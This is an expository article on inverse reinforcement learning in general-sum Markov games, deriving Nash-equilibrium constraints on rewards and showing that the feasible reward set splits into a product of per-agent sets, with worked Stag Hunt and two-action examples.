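# Inverse reinforcement learning in general-sum games: why optimality assumptions for several agents decouple the learning problem

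## What does it mean to infer rewards from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone writes down a reward function, which scores each step of behaviour, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, the learner starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers use it where demonstrating a task is easier than writing a reward function for it.

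Most of the theory concerns a single agent in an environment that has no aims of its own. This does not describe drivers at a junction, bidders in an auction, or a ranger and a poacher. As Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) point out in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, each agent's behaviour in such settings depends both on its own reward and on how the others behave. An observer can still learn the agents' rewards one at a time, rather than solving for them together, when each agent responds optimally to the others and the observer knows how all of them behave. The single-agent problem comes first because it is needed to understand why this works and how useful the separately learned rewards are.

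### One agent

The standard model of decisions made over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

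The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted total of rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total for an agent that first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. To check this, it is enough to compare the policy with single actions rather than with every other policy: $Q^\pi(s,a) \le V^\pi(s)$ must hold for every state and action. Since $V^\pi(s)$ is an average of the Q-values of the actions played, each action with positive probability must satisfy this bound with equality. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the condition in this form, with an equality for played actions and an inequality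 for unplayed ones.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned the condition around, so that the policy is known and the reward is the unknown. Their simplest case has rewards $R(s)$ that depend on the state alone and a policy that plays one action per state. Relabelling the actions lets us call the played one $a_1$ everywhere. Write $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ and $V$ for the lists of rewards and values, one entry per state. The values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The immediate reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so $a_1$ is optimal exactly when it leads to states at least as valuable as any alternative does, that is, when $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$. Substituting for $V$ gives

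$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a_1.$$

Everything multiplying $R$ is known, so we have a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, interpret them geometrically. Each inequality restricts the rewards to one side of a plane through the origin. The feasible reward set contains the reward functions that satisfy every inequality, which are exactly those under which the observed behaviour is optimal.

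### Too many rewards fit

The problem is that the set is large. It always includes the zero reward, because every policy is optimal when an agent earns nothing whatever it does. Komanduru and Honorio call this solution degenerate for that reason.

Excluding the zero reward does not help much, because any policy is optimal under a reward of 0 for the actions it plays and −1 for all others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, in any environment, every policy is optimal for some reward function, and every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some reward function. So observing one policy cannot refute the claim that an agent is optimal for some reward. The optimality assumption is informative only to the extent that it narrows down the possible rewards.

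A less obvious source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any path, the discounted $+\Phi$ from one step cancels the $-\Phi$ from the next, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state. The agent cannot change where it starts, so the value of every action in a state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of actions stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, along with the result that shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the environment.

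Suppose an agent walks from the hall into the kitchen and stays there, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One explanation is that it receives a reward of 1 for every step it begins in the kitchen. If $\Phi$ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, the shaped reward is 9 for walking into the kitchen, −9 for walking out and 0 for staying in either room. An agent with the original reward likes being in the kitchen, while one with the shaped reward likes arriving there, hates leaving and is indifferent to being there. Both walk in and stay, so however long we watch them in this house, we can't tell which reward each one has.

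When the environment is fixed, the ambiguity is wider still. Rearranging the optimality condition gives every feasible reward in one formula:

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \zeta(s,a).$$

Here $V$ can be any function of the state, and $\zeta(s,a)$, the loss from taking action $a$, must be zero for played actions and can be any non-negative number for unplayed ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe much the same freedom, in which one can choose an arbitrary new value function and then adjust the rewards in any way that keeps the same actions optimal. If the policy plays one action per state, there are $|S|$ free values and $|S|(|A|-1)$ free losses, which add up to $|S||A|$, the number of entries in $R$. Perfect knowledge of the policy therefore rules out whole regions of reward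 functions but does not determine any entry of $R$.

Many algorithms add a criterion that picks one reward from the set, such as the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from other policies. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, instead estimate the whole set and leave the choice of reward to the user. Working with the whole set also means that the answer to the question about several agents cannot depend on a selection rule.

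### Several agents

A model does not always need to treat the other agents as agents. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) gives the example of a stock market with many traders, whose effects largely cancel out, so any one trader can reasonably treat the rest as random background. When a few large traders dominate the market, each has to consider what the others might do, so the model should include them all.

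A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, extends an MDP to $n$ agents. It keeps the states, the transition rule and the discount factor. Agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$ from its own set $A_i$, and the joint action $a = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determines both the probabilities of the next state and the reward $R_i(s,a)$ of each agent. Given the state, the agents choose independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. (Game theorists write "player" for agent and "payoff" or "utility" for reward.) The game is an MDP if there is only one agent, and a normal-form game if there is a single step and no state. For two agents, a normal-form game is a pair of tables of rewards.

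A general-sum game places no fixed relation between the agents' rewards, so an observer has to treat them as separate unknowns. In a two-agent zero-sum game, by contrast, one agent's gain is the other's loss, $R_2 = -R_1$. A single table then describes both rewards, and an observer who learns something about one also learns it about the other.

Value and Q-function carry over with a subscript for the agent:

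$$Q_i^\pi(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i^\pi(s'), \qquad V_i^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q_i^\pi(s,a).$$

The superscript is now the joint policy $\pi$, which lists a policy for every agent. Agent $i$ controls only its own part of $\pi$, but its value depends on all of it, so the single-agent notion of optimality no longer works. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call optimality "not well-defined" here. The Stag Hunt, a classic two-player game, shows the problem. Each hunter goes after a stag or a hare, and catching a stag takes both of them. In each cell, the first number is hunter 1's reward.

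| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whether it is optimal to hunt stag depends on what the other hunter does. If the other hunter also hunts stag, then hunting stag is optimal because it yields a payoff of 2, compared with 1 for hunting hare. If the other hunts hare, it is not optimal because it yields 0, while hunting hare still yields 1.

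A Nash equilibrium specifies everybody's behaviour at once. It is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone:

$$V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{, state } s \text{ and alternative policy } \pi_i',$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require the inequality in every state, as here. Fu and colleagues require it only for the expected return from the start of the game, which leaves behaviour free in states that the agents never reach. The most that any agent could gain by deviating alone is the Nash gap, which is zero at an equilibrium.

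The Stag Hunt has three equilibria: both hunters hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each tosses a fair coin to choose. Against a partner who tosses a coin, hunting stag yields $\tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$ on average, the same as hunting hare. In an MDP all optimal policies have the same value, but these three equilibria give each hunter 2, 1 and 1 respectively. An observer who sees both hunters hunt hare should therefore not conclude that they prefer hares to sharing a stag.

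### What the learner sees

Freihaut and Ramponi define the multi-agent inverse problem as a pair consisting of a Markov game without its rewards and a Nash equilibrium of the complete game. The learner receives the states, actions, transition rule and discount factor, along with either the equilibrium policies or actions sampled from them, but it never observes a reward. This assumption is usual in the field but demanding in two respects.

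The learner has to be told what kind of solution the agents are playing because, as Lin and colleagues note, it cannot infer this from their actions. Two hunters who both take hares may be stuck in the worse equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, or they may be a team that maximises its total reward and prefers hares. The learner would infer different rewards from the same behaviour in each case.

The other is that all the data must come from a single equilibrium. Suppose both hunters go for stag in 70 per cent of villages and both go for hare in the rest, so that every pair is at an equilibrium. A learner who pools the villages will estimate that each hunter chooses stag with probability 0.7. Against such a partner, the expected reward is 1.4 for hunting stag and 1 for hunting hare, so an optimal hunter would never choose hare. The true rewards therefore fail the test, even though every hunter behaved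 optimally.

The notation from here on is as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $i$, $-i$ | one of the $n$ agents; all agents except $i$ |
| $s$, $a_i$, $a$ | state; agent $i$'s action; joint action |
| $P(s' \mid s,a)$, $\gamma$ | transition rule; discount factor |
| $R_i(s,a)$ | agent $i$'s reward |
| $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$, $\pi = (\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ | agent $i$'s policy; joint policy |
| $V_i^\pi(s)$, $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$ | agent $i$'s value and Q-function under $\pi$ |
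| $\pi^E$ | the observed joint policy |
| a hat, as in $\hat R_i$ | a quantity that the learner has inferred or estimated |

### From 2010 to 2026

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the problem with several agents. They learned the agents' rewards from uncoordinated behaviour so that a central controller could then coordinate them, and tested the idea on traffic routing. Their model left out strategic interaction. In 2012 Reddy and colleagues added equilibrium play, with a method for general-sum games that infers the agents' rewards one by one. Lin and colleagues then covered five solution concepts for two agents, and in 2021 Fu and colleagues explicitly reduced the $n$-agent problem to $n$ single-agent ones. All of these methods return particular rewards. The theory of the whole feasible set came later. Freihaut and Ramponi,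 in the first version of their paper from 2024, knew of no earlier characterisation for observed equilibria, and their 2025 version added noisy agents, who play better actions more often but not always. In 2026 Barbara and colleagues established how many observed actions it takes to estimate the set in two-agent normal-form games, while Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, treated zero-sum games between noisy agents. Two papers from October 2026 start from the ambiguity that remains. *MA-UITD* (2026) describes a method that aims for one representative reward per agent and does not claim to recover the true ones. Bergerault and colleagues replace passive observation with a learner that chooses its own policies to see how the other agent responds.

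## What constraints does a Nash equilibrium put on rewards?

The Nash condition compares each agent's observed policy with infinitely many alternatives, but the learner only has to check one action at a time, as with a single agent. This gives one linear constraint on the rewards for each agent, state and action.

### One deviation at a time

Suppose agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$ and then goes back to its observed policy, while the other agents follow theirs throughout. Agent $i$ does not know what the others are about to do, only how likely each action is, so its expected total is an average over their actions:

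$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi^E_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q_i^{\pi^E}(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The deviation does not pay if

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) \le V_i^{\pi^E}(s).$$

If this inequality holds for every agent, state and action, the observed joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. That is not obvious, because an agent could change its policy in many states at once and accept a loss in one of them for the sake of a gain in another. The performance-difference lemma shows that such plans never help. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) gives a version for the case where one agent switches to a policy $\pi_i'$ and the others stay put. Starting from state $s_0$, the agent's value changes by

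$$V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi^E_{-i})}(s_0) - V_i^{\pi^E}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d(s) \sum_{a_i} \pi_i'(a_i \mid s)\left[\bar Q_i(s,a_i) - V_i^{\pi^E}(s)\right],$$

where $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ under its new policy. Neither $d(s)$ nor $\pi_i'(a_i \mid s)$ is ever negative. So if no bracket is positive, no change of policy raises the agent's value. Conversely, if the bracket is positive for some action in some state $s$, an agent that starts in $s$ does better by always taking that action there. The single-action inequalities are therefore equivalent to the Nash condition.

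Economists know this as the one-shot deviation principle. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) uses it to extend results about one-step games to dynamic games. Lin and colleagues rely on the same idea when they treat the Q-values in each state as the rewards of a one-step game. The agents are at an equilibrium of the whole game exactly when they play an equilibrium of each state's one-step game.

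### Played and unplayed actions

As with a single agent, the bound must hold with equality for every action that the agent plays:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = V_i^{\pi^E}(s) \ \text{ if } \pi_i^E(a_i \mid s) > 0, \qquad \bar Q_i(s,a_i) \le V_i^{\pi^E}(s) \ \text{ if } \pi_i^E(a_i \mid s) = 0.$$

Barbara and colleagues divide the constraints the same way for normal-form games, although they use losses instead of rewards, which reverses the inequalities.

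An agent that randomises must therefore be indifferent between the actions it plays. Game theorists usually use this fact to work out the probabilities from known rewards, as *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) does for a variant of Matching Pennies. In the inverse problem we know the probabilities and want the rewards.

Take a game with one state, in which agent 1 chooses U or D and agent 2 chooses L or R. Agent 1 plays U with probability 2/3, and agent 2 plays L with probability 1/4. Every joint action leads back to the same state, so the future is the same whatever the agents do, and only the immediate rewards matter for the comparison. Agent 1 plays both of its actions, so they must be equally good against agent 2's mixture:

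$$\tfrac14 R_1(U,L) + \tfrac34 R_1(U,R) = \tfrac14 R_1(D,L) + \tfrac34 R_1(D,R).$$

Agent 2 also plays both of its actions, so L and R must be equally good for it when agent 1 plays U two times in three. Clearing the fractions gives

$$\begin{aligned} R_1(U,L) + 3R_1(U,R) &= R_1(D,L) + 3R_1(D,R), \\ 2R_2(U,L) + R_2(D,L) &= 2R_2(U,R) + R_2(D,R). \end{aligned}$$

These are the only restrictions on the rewards, so we have two equations for eight unknowns.

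The coefficients 1 and 3 in agent 1's equation come from agent 2's mixture. Agent 1's own probability of playing U, 2/3, does not appear in the equation, which would be the same if that probability were 1/100. As long as agent 1 mixes, playing U more often does not mean that it likes U more, because an agent that preferred U even slightly would play it every time. Agent 1 is indifferent between its actions, and 2/3 is the frequency that makes agent 2 indifferent too. To learn about agent 1's rewards from a mixed equilibrium, we therefore have to look at how often agent 2 plays each action.

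Here is one game that satisfies both equations, with agent 1's reward first in each cell.

| | Agent 2: L | Agent 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: U** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: D** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both sides of the equation equal 3 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. Both equations still hold if we reverse the sign of all of agent 2's rewards, although agent 2 would then want to avoid the outcomes it previously wanted to reach.

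Now suppose that agent 1 always plays U, while agent 2 still plays L with probability 1/4. The constraints become

$$R_1(U,L) + 3R_1(U,R) \ge R_1(D,L) + 3R_1(D,R), \qquad R_2(U,L) = R_2(U,R).$$

Agent 1's equation has become an inequality, because D may now be worse than U. Agent 1 never plays D, so agent 2's rewards in that row do not affect its choice and no longer appear in its equation.

### The constraints in matrix form

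With more than one state, the Q-values also include future rewards, which depend on the policies and the transition rule. The constraints are still linear in the rewards, which is easy to see in the matrix form given by Lin and colleagues.

List all of agent $i$'s rewards in one long vector $r_i$, with an entry for every state and joint action. Let $B_\pi$ be the matrix that averages over joint actions, so that $B_\pi r_i$ gives the agent's expected immediate reward in each state. Let $P$ be the matrix with a row of next-state probabilities for each state and joint action. Then $G_\pi = B_\pi P$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the joint policy. As in the single-agent case, the values satisfy $V_i = B_\pi r_i + \gamma G_\pi V_i$, so

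$$V_i = (I - \gamma G_\pi)^{-1} B_\pi r_i.$$

The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. The Q-values are then also a known matrix times $r_i$:

$$Q_i = r_i + \gamma P V_i = D_\pi r_i, \qquad D_\pi = I + \gamma P (I - \gamma G_\pi)^{-1} B_\pi.$$

To test a deviation to $a_i$, replace agent $i$'s part of the averaging matrix by one that always picks $a_i$, and call the result $B_{\pi \mid a_i}$. Agent $i$ cannot gain from $a_i$ in any state if

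$$(B_{\pi \mid a_i} - B_\pi)\, D_\pi\, r_i \le 0.$$

Lin and colleagues prove that, for two agents, these inequalities are necessary and sufficient for a Nash equilibrium. Although $B_{\pi \mid a_i}$ picks $a_i in every state, each row corresponds to a deviation in only one state, because the Q-values are computed for an agent that returns to its observed policy afterwards. Freihaut and Ramponi extend Lin and colleagues' result to any number of agents in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write the middle matrix as $(I - \gamma P B_\pi)^{-1}$, which is another form of $D_\pi$.

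In the one-state example, put the joint actions in the order (U,L), (U,R), (D,L), (D,R). The two tests for agent 1 have the rows

$$\begin{aligned} B_{\pi \mid U} - B_\pi &= \tfrac{1}{12}\,(1,\ 3,\ -1,\ -3), \\ B_{\pi \mid D} - B_\pi &= -\tfrac{1}{6}\,(1,\ 3,\ -1,\ -3). \end{aligned}$$

The matrix $D_\pi$ only adds the same future value to every entry, and this value cancels because each row sums to zero. The first test requires $R_1(U,L) + 3R_1(U,R) - R_1(D,L) - 3R_1(D,R)$ to be at most zero, and the second requires it to be at least zero. It must therefore equal zero, which is the equation found earlier.

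These constraints are nonlinear in the policies, which multiply one another in $B_\pi$ and also appear inside an inverse. The nonlinearity matters a great deal for the forward problem of finding an equilibrium when the rewards are known, which Freihaut and Ramponi describe as computationally intractable in general-sum Markov games. In the inverse problem, the policies are given, so every matrix is known and the nonlinearity causes no difficulty.

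To see how future rewards enter, consider a small Markov game that Freihaut and Ramponi use in a proof. In the starting state $s_0$, each of two agents chooses $x$ or $y$. If both choose $x$, they move to $s_1$ and stay there for ever. If both choose $y$, they move to $s_3$ for ever, and if their choices differ, to $s_2$ for ever. Suppose that both agents choose $x$, that rewards after the first step depend only on the state, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. A reward received on every step from the next one onwards is then worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$ times its size, so the constraint on agent 1 in $s_0$ is

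$$R_1(s_0,x,x) + 9R_1(s_1) \ge R_1(s_0,y,x) + 9R_1(s_2).$$

In the original game, agent 1 receives 3 for the first step and 1 per step in $s_1$, or 0 if it deviates, so the inequality is $12 \ge 0$. But the behaviour would also fit an agent that gets −8 for the first step, since $-8 + 9$ is still positive. The reward in $s_3$ does not appear in the constraint because both agents would have to switch to $y$ to get there, and the Nash condition only covers one agent switching alone.

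### The feasible reward set

With several agents, the feasible reward set contains every list of rewards under which the observed joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, that is, all $r_1,\dots,r_n$ with

$$(B_{\pi^E \mid a_i} - B_{\pi^E})\, D_{\pi^E}\, r_i \le 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and action } a_i.$$

Each agent's constraints contain only that agent's reward.

The constraints are linear with zero on the right-hand side, so adding two feasible rewards, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another feasible reward. The feasible set is therefore an unbounded convex cone. In practice we usually know or assume a limit on the size of the rewards. Barbara and colleagues, for example, restrict every entry to lie between −1 and 1. This adds two linear inequalities per entry and reduces the cone to a convex polytope, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a polygon.

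If an agent plays every one of its actions in every state, all of its constraints are equations. Its feasible rewards then form a linear subspace, so whenever a reward $R_i$ is feasible, $-R_i$ is too. As in the one-state example, an observer cannot tell from the agent's behavior which of the two is its reward. An unplayed action rules out $-R_i$ if taking it would lower the agent's expected return under $R_i$, because it would then raise the return under $-R_i$.

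A reward can be in the feasible set even if the game has other equilibria besides the observed one. Requiring the observed equilibrium to be unique is a stronger condition and generally a messier one. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023), which studies an attacker who wants a chosen policy to look like the equilibrium, imposes this condition in games where one Q-function describes both agents, as in a zero-sum game. For a deterministic policy, the Q-functions that make it the unique equilibrium again form a polytope.

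### Counting constraints and unknowns

The number of joint actions is $|A| = |A_1| \times \dots \times |A_n|$. Agent $i$'s reward has $|S||A|$ entries, one for each state and joint action. The Nash condition puts $|S||A_i|$ constraints on this reward, one for each state and each of the agent's own actions.

One constraint per state is redundant. The value $V_i(s)$ is the average of $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$ over the played actions, so if all but one of these $\bar Q_i$ values equal $V_i(s)$, the last one must too. If agent $i$ plays $k$ of its actions in a state, that state contributes $k-1$ independent equations and $|A_i| - k$ inequalities. Over all states there are $|S|(|A_i|-1)$ constraints, and only the equations reduce the dimension of the feasible set.

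In a game with 10 states and 5 actions per agent, an agent on its own has 50 unknown rewards and 40 constraints. If it plays every action in every state, all 40 are equations and 10 degrees of freedom remain, one for the value of each state. Adding a second agent gives the first 250 unknown rewards but still only 40 constraints, so at least 210 degrees of freedom remain. Adding a third raises the unknowns to 1,250, but the constraints stay at 40.

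The imbalance arises because an agent's reward can depend on every agent's actions, while its policy describes only its own. Freihaut and Ramponi make the same comparison for two noisy agents, and Bergerault and colleagues do so for a one-state game. If the observed agent has $|B|$ actions and its opponent has $|A|$, they obtain $|B|-1$ equations for up to $|A||B|$ unknown rewards. A long record of play does not correct the imbalance, since it only makes the policy estimates more accurate. The equations for agent $i$ involve its rewards averaged over the other agents' actions, and many sets of rewards have the same average.

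### An explicit formula for pure equilibria

The inequalities are convenient for testing a given reward, but they do not directly show what the feasible rewards look like. In the single-agent case a formula did this by choosing a value function and then subtracting a loss for each action. The same approach works here:

$$R_i(s,a) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_i(s') - \zeta_i(s,a).$$

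Again, $V_i$ can be any function of the state. The loss $\zeta_i(s,a)$ now depends on the joint action, and the Nash condition restricts only its average over the other agents' observed actions. This average must be zero for each action agent $i$ plays and non-negative for each action it does not play.

We can check the formula by averaging it over the observed joint policy. The losses cancel, leaving $V_i = B_{\pi^E} r_i + \gamma G_{\pi^E} V_i$. This equation has only one solution, so the chosen function $V_i$ is the agent's value function. It follows that $Q_i(s,a) = V_i(s) - \zeta_i(s,a)$, and the conditions on the average loss are the equalities and inequalities derived above. Conversely, any feasible reward fits the formula with $V_i$ as its value function and $\zeta_i = V_i - Q_i$.

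At a pure equilibrium, each agent plays a single action in each state, so the conditions apply to individual joint actions rather than to averages over them.

| Joint action in state $s$ | Loss $\zeta_i(s,a)$ |
|---|---|
| Every agent plays its observed action | zero |
| Only agent $i$ deviates | zero or positive |
| At least one other agent deviates | any number, positive or negative |

The last row covers most of the entries once the other agents have more than a few actions between them. The loss can be any number in those entries, so the reward can be too.

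The appendix of Freihaut and Ramponi contains a similar formula, but it sets the loss to zero whenever another agent deviates. That would fix the reward at those joint actions once the value function has been chosen, which is too restrictive. In a one-shot Stag Hunt where both hunters are observed hunting stag, hunter 1 earns 2. The formula would then require hunter 1 to earn 2 whenever hunter 2 hunts hare, whichever animal hunter 1 hunts. In the actual game hunter 1 earns 0 or 1 in those cases, so the formula excludes the true rewards even though both hunters are playing an equilibrium.

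It also conflicts with the paper's own treatment of the Stag Hunt. There, Freihaut and Ramponi state correctly that the only constraints are

$$R_1(\text{stag},\text{stag}) \ge R_1(\text{hare},\text{stag}), \qquad R_2(\text{stag},\text{stag}) \ge R_2(\text{stag},\text{hare}),$$

and that all other entries are free. One of the feasible rewards they list gives hunter 1 a reward of 2 at the equilibrium, 0 when only hunter 2 switches to hare, and −1 when both do. Their formula would rule this reward out.

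The mistake is in the last step of a supporting proof, which sets the loss equal to $V_i - Q_i$ for every joint action. Where another agent deviates, the formula multiplies this loss by zero, so it cannot recover the Q-value used to calculate the loss. The formula produces only feasible rewards, but it misses most of them. For each hunter, it describes a two-dimensional family of rewards, while the feasible set is four-dimensional. The paper's main theorems on noisy agents do not use the formula.

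Some stronger solution concepts do restrict the entries in the last row of the table. Lin and colleagues consider the coordination equilibrium, in which every agent gets the most it could from any joint action. At a pure coordination equilibrium, the loss must be non-negative for every joint action, including those where other agents deviate. Both hunters hunting stag is one such equilibrium. A learner who knew the hunters were playing a coordination equilibrium could conclude that hunter 1 never earns more than it does when both hunt stag, but would not know how much less hunter 1 earns when hunter 2 hunts hare.

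## Why does the joint problem split agent by agent?

An agent's reward affects the other agents only through the agent's behavior. In the Stag Hunt, hunter 1 cares how much hunter 2 values a stag only because it helps predict which animal hunter 2 will go after. An observer who already knows how hunter 2 behaves would learn nothing more about hunter 1's reward by learning hunter 2's. Accordingly, each Nash constraint contains only one agent's reward, so the observer can infer the agents' rewards separately.

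### The feasible set is a product

Take a Markov game without its rewards and an observed joint policy $\pi^E$. Let $\mathcal F_i$ be the set of rewards that satisfy agent $i$'s own constraints:

$$\mathcal F_i = \{\, r_i : (B_{\pi^E \mid a_i} - B_{\pi^E})\, D_{\pi^E}\, r_i \le 0 \ \text{ for every } a_i \in A_i \,\}.$$

Let $\mathcal F$ be the joint feasible set from the previous section, whose members are lists $(r_1,\dots,r_n)$. The result is as follows.

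**Proposition.** $\mathcal F = \mathcal F_1 \times \mathcal F_2 \times \dots \times \mathcal F_n$.

The right-hand side is a Cartesian product. It contains every list that we can form by taking one reward from each of the sets.

*Proof.* A list of rewards belongs to $\mathcal F$ exactly when it satisfies the constraints of all the agents. The matrices in agent $i$'s constraints depend only on the policies, the transition rule and the discount factor, all of which the learner knows. The only unknown in these constraints is $r_i$, so the list satisfies them exactly when $r_i$ is in $\mathcal F_i$. It satisfies everyone's constraints exactly when this is true for each $i$, which is what it means to belong to the product. ∎

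Barbara and colleagues write the feasible set of a two-agent normal-form game as a product of this form. They do the same for approximate equilibria, in which each agent could gain at most $\alpha$ by deviating. The set is still a product because the Nash gap is the largest of the individual gains, which is at most $\alpha$ exactly when every gain is. A limit on the sum of the gains would not split this way, because a reward that gave agent 1 a larger gain from deviating would leave a smaller permitted gain for agent 2.

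Because the joint feasible set is a product, we can combine any feasible reward for one agent with any feasible reward for another. In the one-state game from the previous section, each agent has four unknown rewards and one equation, so each feasible set has three dimensions and the joint set has six. Reversing the sign of agent 2's rewards, as we did there, requires no change to agent 1's. An observer who learned agent 1's reward exactly still could not tell from it whether the two agents have common or opposed interests.

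The learner can therefore also be wrong about one agent without affecting what it infers about another. Suppose agent 2 plays L a quarter of the time out of habit rather than to optimise anything. Agent 1's equation stays the same, because it depends on how often agent 2 plays L, not why. Or suppose the learner considers only a narrow class of rewards, and none of them fits agent 2. Then $\mathcal F_2$ is empty and so is the product, but $\mathcal F_1$ is unchanged. By treating the agents separately, the learner can tell which of them its model fails to explain.

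### The conditions

The proof uses the first three conditions below. The fourth matters only if the goal is to recover a single reward for each agent instead of the whole set.

1. The learner knows the policies of all the agents. Agent 1's constraints do not contain agent 2's reward, but they do contain agent 2's policy, so a record of agent 1's behaviour alone is not enough.
2. No restriction links the agents' rewards. Limits on each agent separately, such as requiring every entry to lie between −1 and 1, do no harm. In a zero-sum game, however, choosing one agent's reward fixes the other's.
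3. Each optimality condition contains only its own agent's reward. This is true of the Nash condition but not of a team that maximises its total reward, where the condition is about $r_1 + r_2$.
4. The criterion for choosing among feasible rewards is a sum with one term per agent.

When all four hold, the joint choice also splits:

$$\min_{(r_1,\dots,r_n) \in \mathcal F}\ \sum_i f_i(r_i) \;=\; \sum_i\ \min_{r_i \in \mathcal F_i} f_i(r_i).$$

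Here $f_i$ is a penalty on agent $i$'s reward, for example its size. The two sides are equal because the choice of $r_1$ neither restricts the choice of $r_2$ nor changes its penalty. If the criterion favoured similar rewards for the two agents, for example by penalising the distance between $r_1$ and $r_2$, the feasible set would still be a product, but the learner would have to choose both rewards together.

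Criteria that separate by agent are common. Lin and colleagues, for instance, start from a prior over the rewards and look for the most probable feasible ones. They assume that the two agents' rewards are independent under the prior and that each has a Gaussian distribution. The logarithm of the prior is then a sum of one quadratic term per agent, so when the constraints also separate, the optimisation problem splits into two, one for each agent.

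### The problem that each agent faces

Another way to see the split is to look at the game from the position of one agent. If the others' policies never change, agent $i$ can treat them as part of the environment, which then behaves like an MDP. Fu and colleagues call this the induced MDP and base their reduction to single-agent problems on it. It has the same states and discount factor as the game, and its actions are those of agent $i$. Its transition rule and rewards are averages over what the others do:

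$$\bar P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi^E_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

$$\bar R_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi^E_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

Suppose that agent 2 plays L with probability 0.25 in some state. If agent 1 plays U there, the game moves to state 2 with probability 0.8 when agent 2 plays L and 0.4 when it plays R. For agent 1, the probability of reaching state 2 by playing U is

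$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5.$$

If agent 2 played L with probability 0.75 instead, the answer would be 0.7. The game is the same in both cases, but agent 1 faces a different MDP.

To connect this with the earlier constraints, average the equation for $Q_i$ over the other agents' actions:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = \bar R_i(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\, V_i^{\pi^E}(s').$$

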